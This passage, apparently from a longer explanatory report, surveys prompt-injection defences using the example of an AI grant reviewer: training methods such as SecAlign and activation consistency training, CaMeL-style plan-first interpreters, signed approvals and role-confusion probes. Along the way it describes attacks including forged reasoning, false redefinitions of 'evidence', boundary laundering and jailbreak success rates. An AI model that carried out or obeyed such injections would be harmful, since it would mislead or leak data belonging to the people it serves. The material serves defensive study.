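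L = −log σ( β log[πθ(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[πθ(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here πθ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The setting β, which is 0.1 in the experiments, controls how strongly changes from the original model affect the loss. Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred answer stays equally likely while the rejected one becomes e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.31.

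The injected question comes from another training example, whose existing correct answer becomes the rejected one, so nobody has to write or label the answers.

The strongest search-based attack succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% against Llama3-8B-Instruct. StruQ lowered these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign lowered them to 1% and 8%, although SecAlign's training had used only simple injections. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and the answer-quality score did not fall.

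An outside test found that the defences reduced answer quality more than the original comparison had shown. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, pointed out that the original comparison judged both the defended and undefended models against a much older one. Two models can beat a weak model equally often without being equally good. When they compared the defended Llama models directly with the undefended one, StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, whereas equally good models would win about 50% of the time.

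Jia and colleagues also measured performance on tasks with known answers. On a set of seven language tasks, the undefended model scored 0.65, StruQ 0.54 and SecAlign 0.48. On general-knowledge questions, the scores were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.34. The foundation could be worse off with a reviewer that resists notes but misreads more applications.

The two teams also got very different results for GPT-4o mini. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that a simple "ignore" attack succeeded 1% of the time when they put the data in a tool's output. Jia and colleagues' attack, which combined several handwritten techniques and used a wide range of injected tasks, scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on their two benchmarks. The SecAlign team had injected the same command, to print a particular word, in most of its tests. A model can learn to resist that command more easily than it can learn to treat everything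 in the data as data.

Meta SecAlign applies an improved version of the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It adds a separate role for untrusted input, so a developer can keep the usual system and user messages for trusted instructions. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it as the first open-source model of commercial quality with a built-in defence against injection. Gong and colleagues' results show that it is still much weaker against injections that try to make it answer the user's own question wrongly. Attacks that outsiders adapted to StruQ and Meta SecAlign have also worked far better than fixed attacks.

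### Marking the source inside the model

Delimiters mark only the edges of a stretch of text, so the model has to keep track of the source of everything in between. Marking every token would be more direct. The mark could go in the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model first turns the token into.

Instructional segment embeddings, a method from Wu and colleagues in 2024, add a second learned list of numbers for the token's role:

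e(token, role) = E(token) + S(role)

E(token) is the ordinary embedding, and S(role) is the same for every token from a given source. The word "evidence" is therefore represented differently when it comes from the foundation's prompt than when it comes from an application. Wu and colleagues reported better robustness without a loss in the ability to follow instructions.

ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025, rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead. The method divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair through a right angle:

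(a, b) becomes (−b, a)

The new pair is as long as the old one but perpendicular to it, since a × (−b) + b × a = 0. This adds no parameters, and the model learns to use the difference during ordinary instruction training. Zverev and colleagues reported that the method made models better at separating instructions from data and more resistant to injection without a loss of usefulness, even though they had not trained the models on attacks.

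Both methods are harder to forge than role tags. An applicant can type something that looks like a tag but can't type a rotated embedding, because the foundation's software chooses the rotation after the applicant finishes writing. But the mark only shows where a token came from. Later layers still have to use that information correctly, and they can also pick up other cues, such as a confident official style. The foundation couldn't add either method to a rented model, since both require changing the model and training it further.

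### Holding the activations steady

Another group of methods works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing and generating text. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) took this approach in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* because training a reasoning model on complete answers requires processing hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning for each example.

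Activation consistency training, or ACT, uses pairs of prompts. One is clean, and the other is the same prompt with an injection added. Both end with the same few tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. ACT trains the model so that its activations at those tokens are the same whether or not the injection is present:

L = E Σₗ Σₜ ‖ hθ(wrapped)[l, t] − h₀(clean)[l, t] ‖²

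In this formula, hθ(wrapped)[l, t] is the activation at layer l and token t of the model in training, given the prompt with the injection. The corresponding h₀ value comes from a frozen copy of the original model, given the clean prompt. The formula sums the squared differences over all layers and the shared tokens, usually about six, and E averages that sum over the training pairs. A second term, using harmless prompts, limits the damage to ordinary performance.

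Shah and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, a related method that trains the model to give the same reasoning and answer with an injection present as it gives without one. They used 500 injection examples and 500 harmless ones. For the adaptive test, they trained a small attacking model against each defended model and counted an attack as successful if any of eight attempts made the reply start with a chosen word. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

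| Model | Fixed attacks: no defence → ACT | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: ACT | Adaptive: BCT | MMLU: no defence → ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% → 0.2% | 100.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% | 60.9% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% → 0.7% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% | 80.3% → 76.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% → 34.2% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% | 75.9% → 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% → 39.3% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 57.4% | 83.1% → 74.9% |
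| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% → 2.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 98.1% | 69.6% → 67.8% |

ACT nearly eliminated the fixed attacks on three of the models, but an adaptive attacker trained against it still succeeded on more than a third of the examples with every model. On Gemma, the attack success rate rose from 2.0% with the fixed attacks to 96.3% with the adaptive attacker. ACT also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on clean classification tasks from 88.8% to 72.1%, while Qwen3-8B's fell by less than one point. BCT protected Phi-4-reasoning from the adaptive attacker better than ACT did, but it reduced that model's accuracy on the clean tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

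The researchers also applied SecAlign's method to Qwen3-8B, and fixed attacks succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ACT. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, because SecAlign's developers didn't design it for reasoning models.

A further experiment suggests why a defence that acts before the reasoning starts might help. Shah and colleagues trained models to resist jailbreaks, then replaced their reasoning with reasoning from an undefended model that had decided to comply with a harmful request. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models lost much of their resistance. This matters for frameworks because attackers often imitate a model's reasoning. But the experiment tested refusals, and refusing a harmful request is a simpler decision than scoring an application by the right criteria.

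In principle, a trainer could also use ACT on redefinitions, since the formula doesn't require the added text to contain an order. The trainer would pair an application with a copy that includes a false definition of "evidence". Choosing the pairs would be difficult, because the model must still respond to honest additions, such as a note that the letters of support are in the second appendix. Shah and colleagues tested only single exchanges. An agent reads new outside text after every tool call, so the defence would have to work each time.

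Limits on activations can also keep a model in character. In work with Anthropic that appeared in January 2026, Lu and colleagues identified an "assistant axis", a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far it is behaving as its usual helpful assistant. If v is that direction, with length 1, and h is the current activation, they keep the model from drifting too far by setting a minimum τ:

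h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v) v

The formula leaves h unchanged when h · v is at least τ, and otherwise adds just enough of v to h to raise h · v to τ. Lu and colleagues reported that this made models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, with little effect on their abilities.

This might stop an applicant from making the reviewer act like a lenient retired mentor. But it doesn't rank instructions, and a model can accept a false definition while otherwise behaving as usual.

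### Which text the training protects against

The foundation has to defend its steps against applicants and, to a lesser extent, against staff who aren't entitled to change them. Only training that ranks the system prompt above user messages addresses both threats. Wallace and colleagues' method does this, as do the later versions by Guo and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, though the last group's main experiments cover only system prompts and user messages. Segment embeddings can also do this if the model has a separate embedding for each role.

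StruQ, SecAlign and ASIDE protect against instructions in text that the software has marked as data. They would suit the applications, which should never instruct the model, but they offer no protection if a user types an instruction into the trusted part of the prompt. The injection version of ACT has the same limit in practice, because its training examples put the task in the system prompt and the injection in the data. Limiting a model's persona does not directly protect the steps or the criteria.

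Any of these methods can fail if the software labels the text wrongly. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to put the task in the system message and outside text in the user message, so that the model can tell them apart. That works for an automated summary, but in the grant review it would give applications the same role as the programme officer's messages. If the model has a separate data role, putting the applications there would avoid this.

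Better training can even make a labelling mistake more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labelling becomes a security requirement once a model has learned to trust privileged tags, because the model gives more weight to whatever appears under them. Ordinary training data strengthens this habit, since most recorded conversations show models following their system prompts. Role training can also teach shortcuts, such as trusting text because of its position instead of its source. The foundation's software has to assign each label before the model reads the text, and training can't enable the model to check whether the label is correct.

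## The view that authority must be enforced outside the model

The foundation's software can identify which text came from an applicant because it put that text into the prompt. A role label passes this information to the model, which may or may not act on it. The software could instead act on it directly. The model may then read any text and produce any output, but ordinary code limits what that output can cause. A persuasive note might change what the model writes, but the code would apply the same limits.

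### The case against relying on the model

David C sets out the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The post warns that developers who know about SQL injection may expect prompt injection to have a similar cure. But a model only predicts the next token, so training it to prioritise instructions, or marking untrusted text, tries to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

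The post compares a model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. One precaution is to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While reading an application, the foundation's model would have only an applicant's privileges, so it couldn't open a rival's file or approve a grant. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model.

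Willison (2025) argues that a defence that works 99% of the time isn't good enough. Separating commands from data protects a database completely when done correctly, and a developer who makes a mistake can restore that protection by fixing it. A model that resists 99% of injections has no equivalent repair, because no single line of code lets the rest through. Attackers also choose their attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

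The strength of this argument depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much damage one success does. An applicant usually gets one attempt per funding round, though they could practise on the same commercial model at home. A misleading review that a committee will read does less damage than an unauthorised payment. The argument is strongest for agents that can send money or private files without anyone checking.

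### How CaMeL works

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its answers in named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

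In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich identified a gap in the design. An injection can't make the privileged model call a new tool, but it can change a value that an existing tool call will use. Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), addresses this by tracking where each value came from.

Suppose the programme officer asks an assistant to send the reviewers' comments on application 117 to the address given in it. In this invented example, the privileged model would write a short program before anyone opens the application:

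```
application = open_application(117)
address     = ask_reader("Find the contact address", application)
comments    = get_comments(117)
send_email(to=address, text=comments)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which must return only an email address. If a note in the application causes the model to return a journalist's address, the program's four lines stay the same, but the last would send confidential comments to the journalist.

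CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which is ordinary software. The interpreter tags each value with capabilities, which record its source and who may read it. It marks `application` as untrusted, along with `address`, which came from it. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks a policy written in advance. The policy might allow comments to go to the applicant's registered address but require the officer's approval for any other.

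Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't simply add more AI. Its quarantined model can be smaller than the one that writes the plan, because tasks such as extracting an address are easier than planning. The smaller model could run on the user's own computer, which would keep private documents from the company that supplies the larger model.

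### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers now usually test CaMeL with AgentDojo, described earlier. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent assigns work to several specialists, and ran 949 attacked tasks per model in each condition. They set no policies, so the test measured only the protection from planning before reading untrusted text. The table gives attack success rates.

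| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In the few attacks that got past the ordinary version, the coordinator inserted text from an untrusted source into its written instructions to another agent, and that agent's planner treated the whole message as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

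GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could not improve its resistance. But the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking this result to mean that GPT-5.5 is immune to attacks designed for it.

The protection made agents less useful. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. CaMeL can follow only the branches planned in advance, so it can't add a step after an unexpected result as an ordinary agent can.

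CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured the difference on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, where the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Turning on policies can sharply reduce the number of tasks a model completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without policies, GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of the runs and MiMo-v2.5 completed 70.8%. With policies, both completed 37.5%. Across both models, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed security runs without policies, and none succeeded in 588 with them. The policies therefore caused most of the loss in usefulness but added little to the protection that the fixed plan already provided.

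The design of the test explains part of this. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of banking task and attack, and found that in 97 of them the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, an attack can't steal money through a plan that only summarises recent transactions. Policies matter more when the plan already includes an action the attacker wants, such as sending a payment.

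A low attack success rate can also hide a failure to do the job, since a reviewer that never finished a review would be hard to manipulate. In one set of runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7, *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL often retrieved the necessary information and then stopped without carrying out the attack or completing the user's task.

### Fixing the plan doesn't make the data true

CaMeL's fixed plan protects control flow, which is the choice and order of actions. Data flow, which determines the values those actions use, is harder to protect because much of the data has to come from outside sources.

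An attacker can influence which part of a fixed plan runs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their planner wrote branches for situations it expected, such as closing a cookie notice if one appeared. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could then get the agent to click through to a malicious site while still following its approved plan. The researchers call this "branch steering".

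*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that imitate the punctuation between the fields of a record. For instance, text in the body of an email might make a model misread who sent it. These attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time against agents that followed a fixed plan and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL. They changed the information the agent used, so they didn't need to change what it was trying to do.

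*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that CaMeL also assumes the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct, and that several permitted actions can still combine to do harm. If a user pastes an attacker's instructions into the request, the planner will treat them as the user's own.

### Simpler designs for particular jobs

Developers who know what an agent is for can often get similar protection without CaMeL's interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, all meant to stop untrusted input from triggering any consequential action once an agent has read it.

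| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which permitted action it picks |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | The answer about the attacker's own document |
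| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before outside data arrives, as in CaMeL | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Anything the software carries forward from that message |

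The right choice depends on what the agent has to do. A customer service bot that only links to a customer's last order or the password page could be an action selector, but that design would be useless for grant review, where the model has to read the application.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check for a proposed design. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

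- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant with all three properties could read an attacker's message, collect private emails and send them away. Removing any one of the properties stops this attack. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without private data, or get a person's approval before sending anything. If a job needs all three properties, Meta says the agent shouldn't work unsupervised.

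A model that reads applications and records scores has the first and third properties, and it satisfies the rule as long as it can't open other applicants' files or the foundation's private records. An applicant could still get it to record an undeserved score. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. But a misleading answer is the main danger for a reviewer, so the foundation needs to protect the model's reasoning as well as its tools.

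### The grant review as a program

The foundation currently gives the model all four steps in one prompt and trusts it to follow them. It could instead write a program that makes a separate model call for each step. Each call would have a typed output, meaning that the answer must fit a form fixed in advance, such as a whole number from 1 to 5. The program could work like this:

| Step | What the model reads | What it can return | What the code does |
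|---|---|---|---|
| List the claims | The application | Up to 40 claims, with page numbers | Rejects any other format |
| Check each claim | One claim and the supporting documents | "Supported", "contradicted" or "no evidence", with a quotation | Makes one call per claim and confirms that the quotation is real |
| Score | The rubric, the claims and the results of the checks | A mark from 1 to 5 for each criterion | Combines the marks using the foundation's weights |
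| State uncertainty | The claims and the results of the checks | "Low", "medium" or "high" | Changes the answer to "high" if too many claims lack evidence |

Several attacks from earlier sections are now impossible, provided the code is correct. An applicant can't cancel the check, because the program makes that call whatever the application contains. For the same reason, the applicant can't add a compliance form before the first step or change the weight of a criterion. Falsely stating that an officer has waived step two has no effect, because the program doesn't check applications for waivers. A note in one application can't affect a rival's review if the program uses fresh calls for each application. Nor can it cause an email to be sent, since none of the calls has access to tools.

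The program guarantees that a check takes place, but not that the model does it well. A model could return "supported" after reading a note saying that the applicant's signed statement counts as evidence. Asking for a quotation helps a little, because the code can confirm that the quoted words appear in a document, though not that they prove the claim.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a model that screens résumés. They suggest having a separate model read each résumé and return a score or a few fixed facts, such as years of experience. A candidate could then no longer tell the system to reject everyone who had worked for a particular company, but could still trick the model into overstating their experience.

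The foundation could make redefinition harder by dividing the judgement into smaller questions. The program could have the model identify what kind of document supports a claim (audited accounts, a published report, a letter from someone else, or the applicant's own statement) instead of judging whether the claim has "evidence". The code would then apply the foundation's rule that an applicant's own statement doesn't count. To get around the rule, an applicant would have to make the model misclassify their signed statement. That is still possible, but staff could spot the error in seconds.

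An attack can also pass between calls. The first call copies claims from the application and the second reads them, so a claim containing a false definition of "evidence" would carry the attack into the second call, much as untrusted text crosses from one agent to another in boundary laundering. The program should pass claims as marked data and never insert them into its instructions. It could also limit their length, or replace them with fixed fields such as "number of people served" where possible.

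Some false statements would get through however the steps were arranged. For example, an applicant could invent an attendance figure and forge a letter to support it without injecting any instruction. The code can't stop the application from influencing the score, because the score has to depend on what the application contains.

### Proving who gave an instruction

The programme officer sometimes needs to waive step two, so the program must be able to recognise a genuine waiver. If the officer logs in to the foundation's system and presses a button, the login may be proof enough. If the waiver is sent by email or through another agent, someone could forge it or alter it on the way.

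A message authentication code solves that problem. The officer's software combines the message m with a secret key k to produce a short tag:

t = HMAC(k, m)

The receiving program recalculates the tag with the same key and compares the two. Changing even one character of the message would almost certainly change the tag, and an applicant without the key has no practical way to produce the right one. A digital signature serves the same purpose, but the officer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a public one.

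The message should specify exactly what it permits. A message that said only "Skip the check" would be risky, because an attacker who got a copy could reuse it for another application. A better message would name step two and application 117, and include an expiry date and a number that the program accepts only once.

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, use this method to control what an agent does. The agent can propose an action, such as emailing an invoice, but can't carry it out. A trusted program adds the identity of the user and the session, then writes the complete request ρ in a standard form, Canon(ρ). It calculates

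h = HMAC(k, Canon(ρ))

and a policy engine approves or rejects that exact request. A separate program, the only one that can send the email, recalculates h before acting. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the values no longer match and the email doesn't go out. The program also rejects approvals that are too old or that someone has already used.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw lowered the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 70.10% to 60.82%. The approvals account for only part of the drop in successful attacks, because SecureClaw also keeps raw private data away from the agent.

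A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved a particular message and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the officer was entitled to waive the check, so the program also needs a list of who may change which steps. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. A signature also doesn't show that the decision was wise, that the officer understood it, or that the officer signed it rather than someone who had stolen the officer's laptop.

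The signature also loses most of its value if the program passes the signed message to the model, which receives the message and its tag as more tokens in the same stream. A model can't reliably calculate an HMAC, and an applicant can easily copy a line saying that the software has verified the message. Even if the model recognises the real message, an unsigned note elsewhere in the prompt can still influence it. The code should therefore check the signature and then make the change itself, for example by leaving out the calls for step two.

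Secret tags in a prompt have the same weakness. A developer might put a random string beside each genuine instruction and tell the model to obey nothing without it. An applicant would struggle to guess the string, but the model might reveal it or obey an instruction that lacks it. The tag is a firm guarantee only if code checks it and removes unauthenticated instructions before the model sees them. Code can do this for a channel that carries only staff instructions, but not for the application, which the model has to read even though nobody at the foundation has authenticated it.

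An officer can also sign untrusted text by accident. If the officer forwards an applicant's note in a signed message and asks the program to "apply the attached guidance", the signature also covers the note. The program should accept signed choices from a short list, such as waiving a named step, and treat any attached text as data.

### Objections and replies

Many jobs don't have four predictable steps. An agent fixing a computer or researching an unfamiliar subject has to change its plans as it learns more. Foerster and colleagues tried to solve this by having the planner write many branches in advance, but their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer use. That loss of performance may be too great for such work.

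Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that developers should build agents for particular applications instead of trying to secure one that can do anything. The grant review suits this approach because the foundation wants the same steps every time. The review would lose some flexibility, since a scorer that sees only a list of claims could miss the merits of an unusual project. The foundation could have a staff member read unusual applications in full.

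Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison considers this one of CaMeL's main weaknesses and thinks ordinary users are unlikely to do it well. A strict policy blocks useful work, as the banking tests showed, while a loose one lets attacks through. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* also tested Progent, a system that restricts tool calls by policy. Attacks still succeeded 22.2% of the time, down from 49.1%, partly because it is hard to write a policy that covers every safe action and no unsafe ones.

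More precise exceptions can recover some of the lost usefulness. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that always enforces its policies. Before it sees any outside data, its planner can mark a specific untrusted value as acceptable for a specific purpose. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No rule about sources can block such an attack, because the user told the agent to trust the source.

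The code that enforces a policy can have errors too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes failed to track secret information. For example, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged, but CaMeL updates a value's tag only when the value changes. Code still has an advantage over a model because programmers can find such an error, repair it and sometimes prove that the repair works. Randori runs on an interpreter whose security properties Garby and colleagues proved with the proof checker Lean.

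Asking a person to approve risky actions creates another problem, because people who see too many requests stop reading them. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. If the foundation's officer had to approve every check of every claim, they would probably soon click "yes" automatically.

The usual answer to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest three levels of control. An agent could read ordinary data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and need stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. They did not test whether this reduces fatigue. At the foundation, the officer could approve only waived steps and final awards, and see the exact change and the evidence for it each time.

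The foundation may also have no programmer, in which case an outside developer could write the program once. It needs only a few model calls, some fixed lists and a rule that no score is recorded until every claim has a result. Staff could still edit the rubric themselves, but the developer would have to make sure that nobody can edit it through a submitted application.

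## Can a model tell who is speaking?

The foundation would need much less code around its model if the model could always distinguish the foundation's words from an applicant's. If a model reliably tracks where each piece of text came from, further training should get it to act on that information, which would weaken the case for enforcement outside the model. But if it infers the source from how the text sounds, protective wording and training both depend on cues that an applicant can imitate.

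### Perceiving a role or remembering an attack

If an agent ignores an instruction on a web page to upload a file of passwords, it may have recognised the page as tool output, whose instructions it should not follow. Or it may have learned to refuse requests for password files after seeing many of them in training. Ye and colleagues call these explanations role perception and attack memorisation. Only role perception would protect against instructions unlike those seen in training.

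Most tests can't show whether a model is telling speakers apart or just recognising attacks, because they always put the attack in the untrusted text. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the attack's position in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, then gave it system prompts with instructions to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They added a line cancelling the restriction to either the user's message or the system prompt. The model should obey that line only when it is in the system prompt.

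The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the line was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second, so training had made the model less sensitive to the source. A developer who looked only at the 99.8% figure would have thought the training had succeeded. The test used only 50 samples and an old model, and there is no obviously correct response to a system prompt that contradicts itself.

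### Reading the role inside the model

A model's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it misidentified the source of an instruction or identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore built role probes, which use a model's activations to estimate the role it assigns to each token.

For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made copies of every passage, each inside the tags of a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. They then trained a linear probe to predict which tags surrounded a token. The copies had identical wording, so the probe could learn only what the tags themselves did to the activations. For a token t with activation hₜ, the reasoning score ("CoTness" in the paper, after "chain of thought") is

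CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

The user, tool and system scores work the same way.

The researchers first tried the probes on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. The reasoning still scored 83% with no tags at all, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, where its user score was 2%. The probes had learned only from tags, but they were responding to style, even when the tags contradicted it.

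One conversation about tomatoes isn't much evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models. This time they put users' messages inside tool tags, much as an indirect injection does.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
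| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tags lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, in which untrusted text that imitates a role gets that role's authority. The confusion was less complete in a more realistic test of 100 attacks on an agent, where commands hidden in web pages averaged a user score of 51% and a tool score of 33%.

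### Forged reasoning

Attackers may want to imitate a model's own reasoning because the model normally acts on conclusions it has already reached without reconsidering them. In the grant review, an applicant could include a passage written like the reviewer's private notes, stating that the reviewer has already checked every claim.

Ye and colleagues tested this kind of forgery with 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models. A separate model wrote a passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that the request was allowed, and the researchers added it to the user's message. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average, ranging from 17% on the most resistant of the GPT-5 models to over 80% on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models. It also succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time against agents, when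 the researchers hid it in a web page beside a command to send out a secret file.

The style of the arguments seems to have mattered more than how persuasive they were. Absurd arguments, such as that the request was fine because the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers rewrote the original arguments in ordinary prose, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered it by 19 percentage points.

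The probe results for gpt-oss-20b fit this account. Forged passages averaged a reasoning score of 79%, above the 68% for the model's real reasoning, perhaps because the forgeries exaggerated its style. Rewriting them lowered the score to 29%.

Other researchers have studied similar attacks under other names, such as "thought injection" in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026). In an informal account of their paper, Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to reject reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, rather than to identify roles correctly. The paper's first author, posting on a forum as charlescye, suspects that heavy adversarial training is responsible and considers it a bad trade-off. If a model no longer acts on its written reasoning, people can't rely on that reasoning to explain what it does.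 The foundation would have the same problem with a reviewer whose written checks had little to do with its scores. But this suspicion is based on anecdotes, and nobody has measured the harm.

### Claiming a role in plain text

Users have no single style to imitate, so for ordinary injections Ye and colleagues varied the label on the command rather than its style. They wrote 212 templates for the same command, which was to send out a secret file. Some templates attributed the command to the user in plain words, some attributed it to a tool, and others copied the message headers of unrelated models. They hid the resulting text in web pages and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent using gpt-oss-20b.

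Naming the user changed how the model represented the command. Templates that named the user made up 24% of all templates but all of the top 5% by user score. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the lowest user scores and 70% of those with the highest.

In the paper's statistical model, among templates that claimed the same role, a rise of 10 percentage points in the user score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The claimed role also made a difference when the score was held constant, so the score doesn't capture everything that matters about a template.

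### Is confusion the cause?

Ye and colleagues say that role confusion causes the obedience. But the probes may instead measure something that predicts obedience without causing it, in which case changing it would not stop the obedience. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), tried to settle the question on a home computer with gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful questions.

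The main results pointed the same way. Mogford then changed the model's activations without changing the text. Pushing them along the probe's reasoning direction barely changed how often attacks succeeded, but pushing them along a direction chosen to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to show anything. A stronger method replaced the activations for a forged passage with those for its plain rewrite. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect.

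Two other findings made Mogford lean towards seeing the probe scores as a thermometer, which registers a change without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the activations for styled and plain passages lay outside the directions that the probes measure, and the reasoning score stopped predicting success once the style was held constant.

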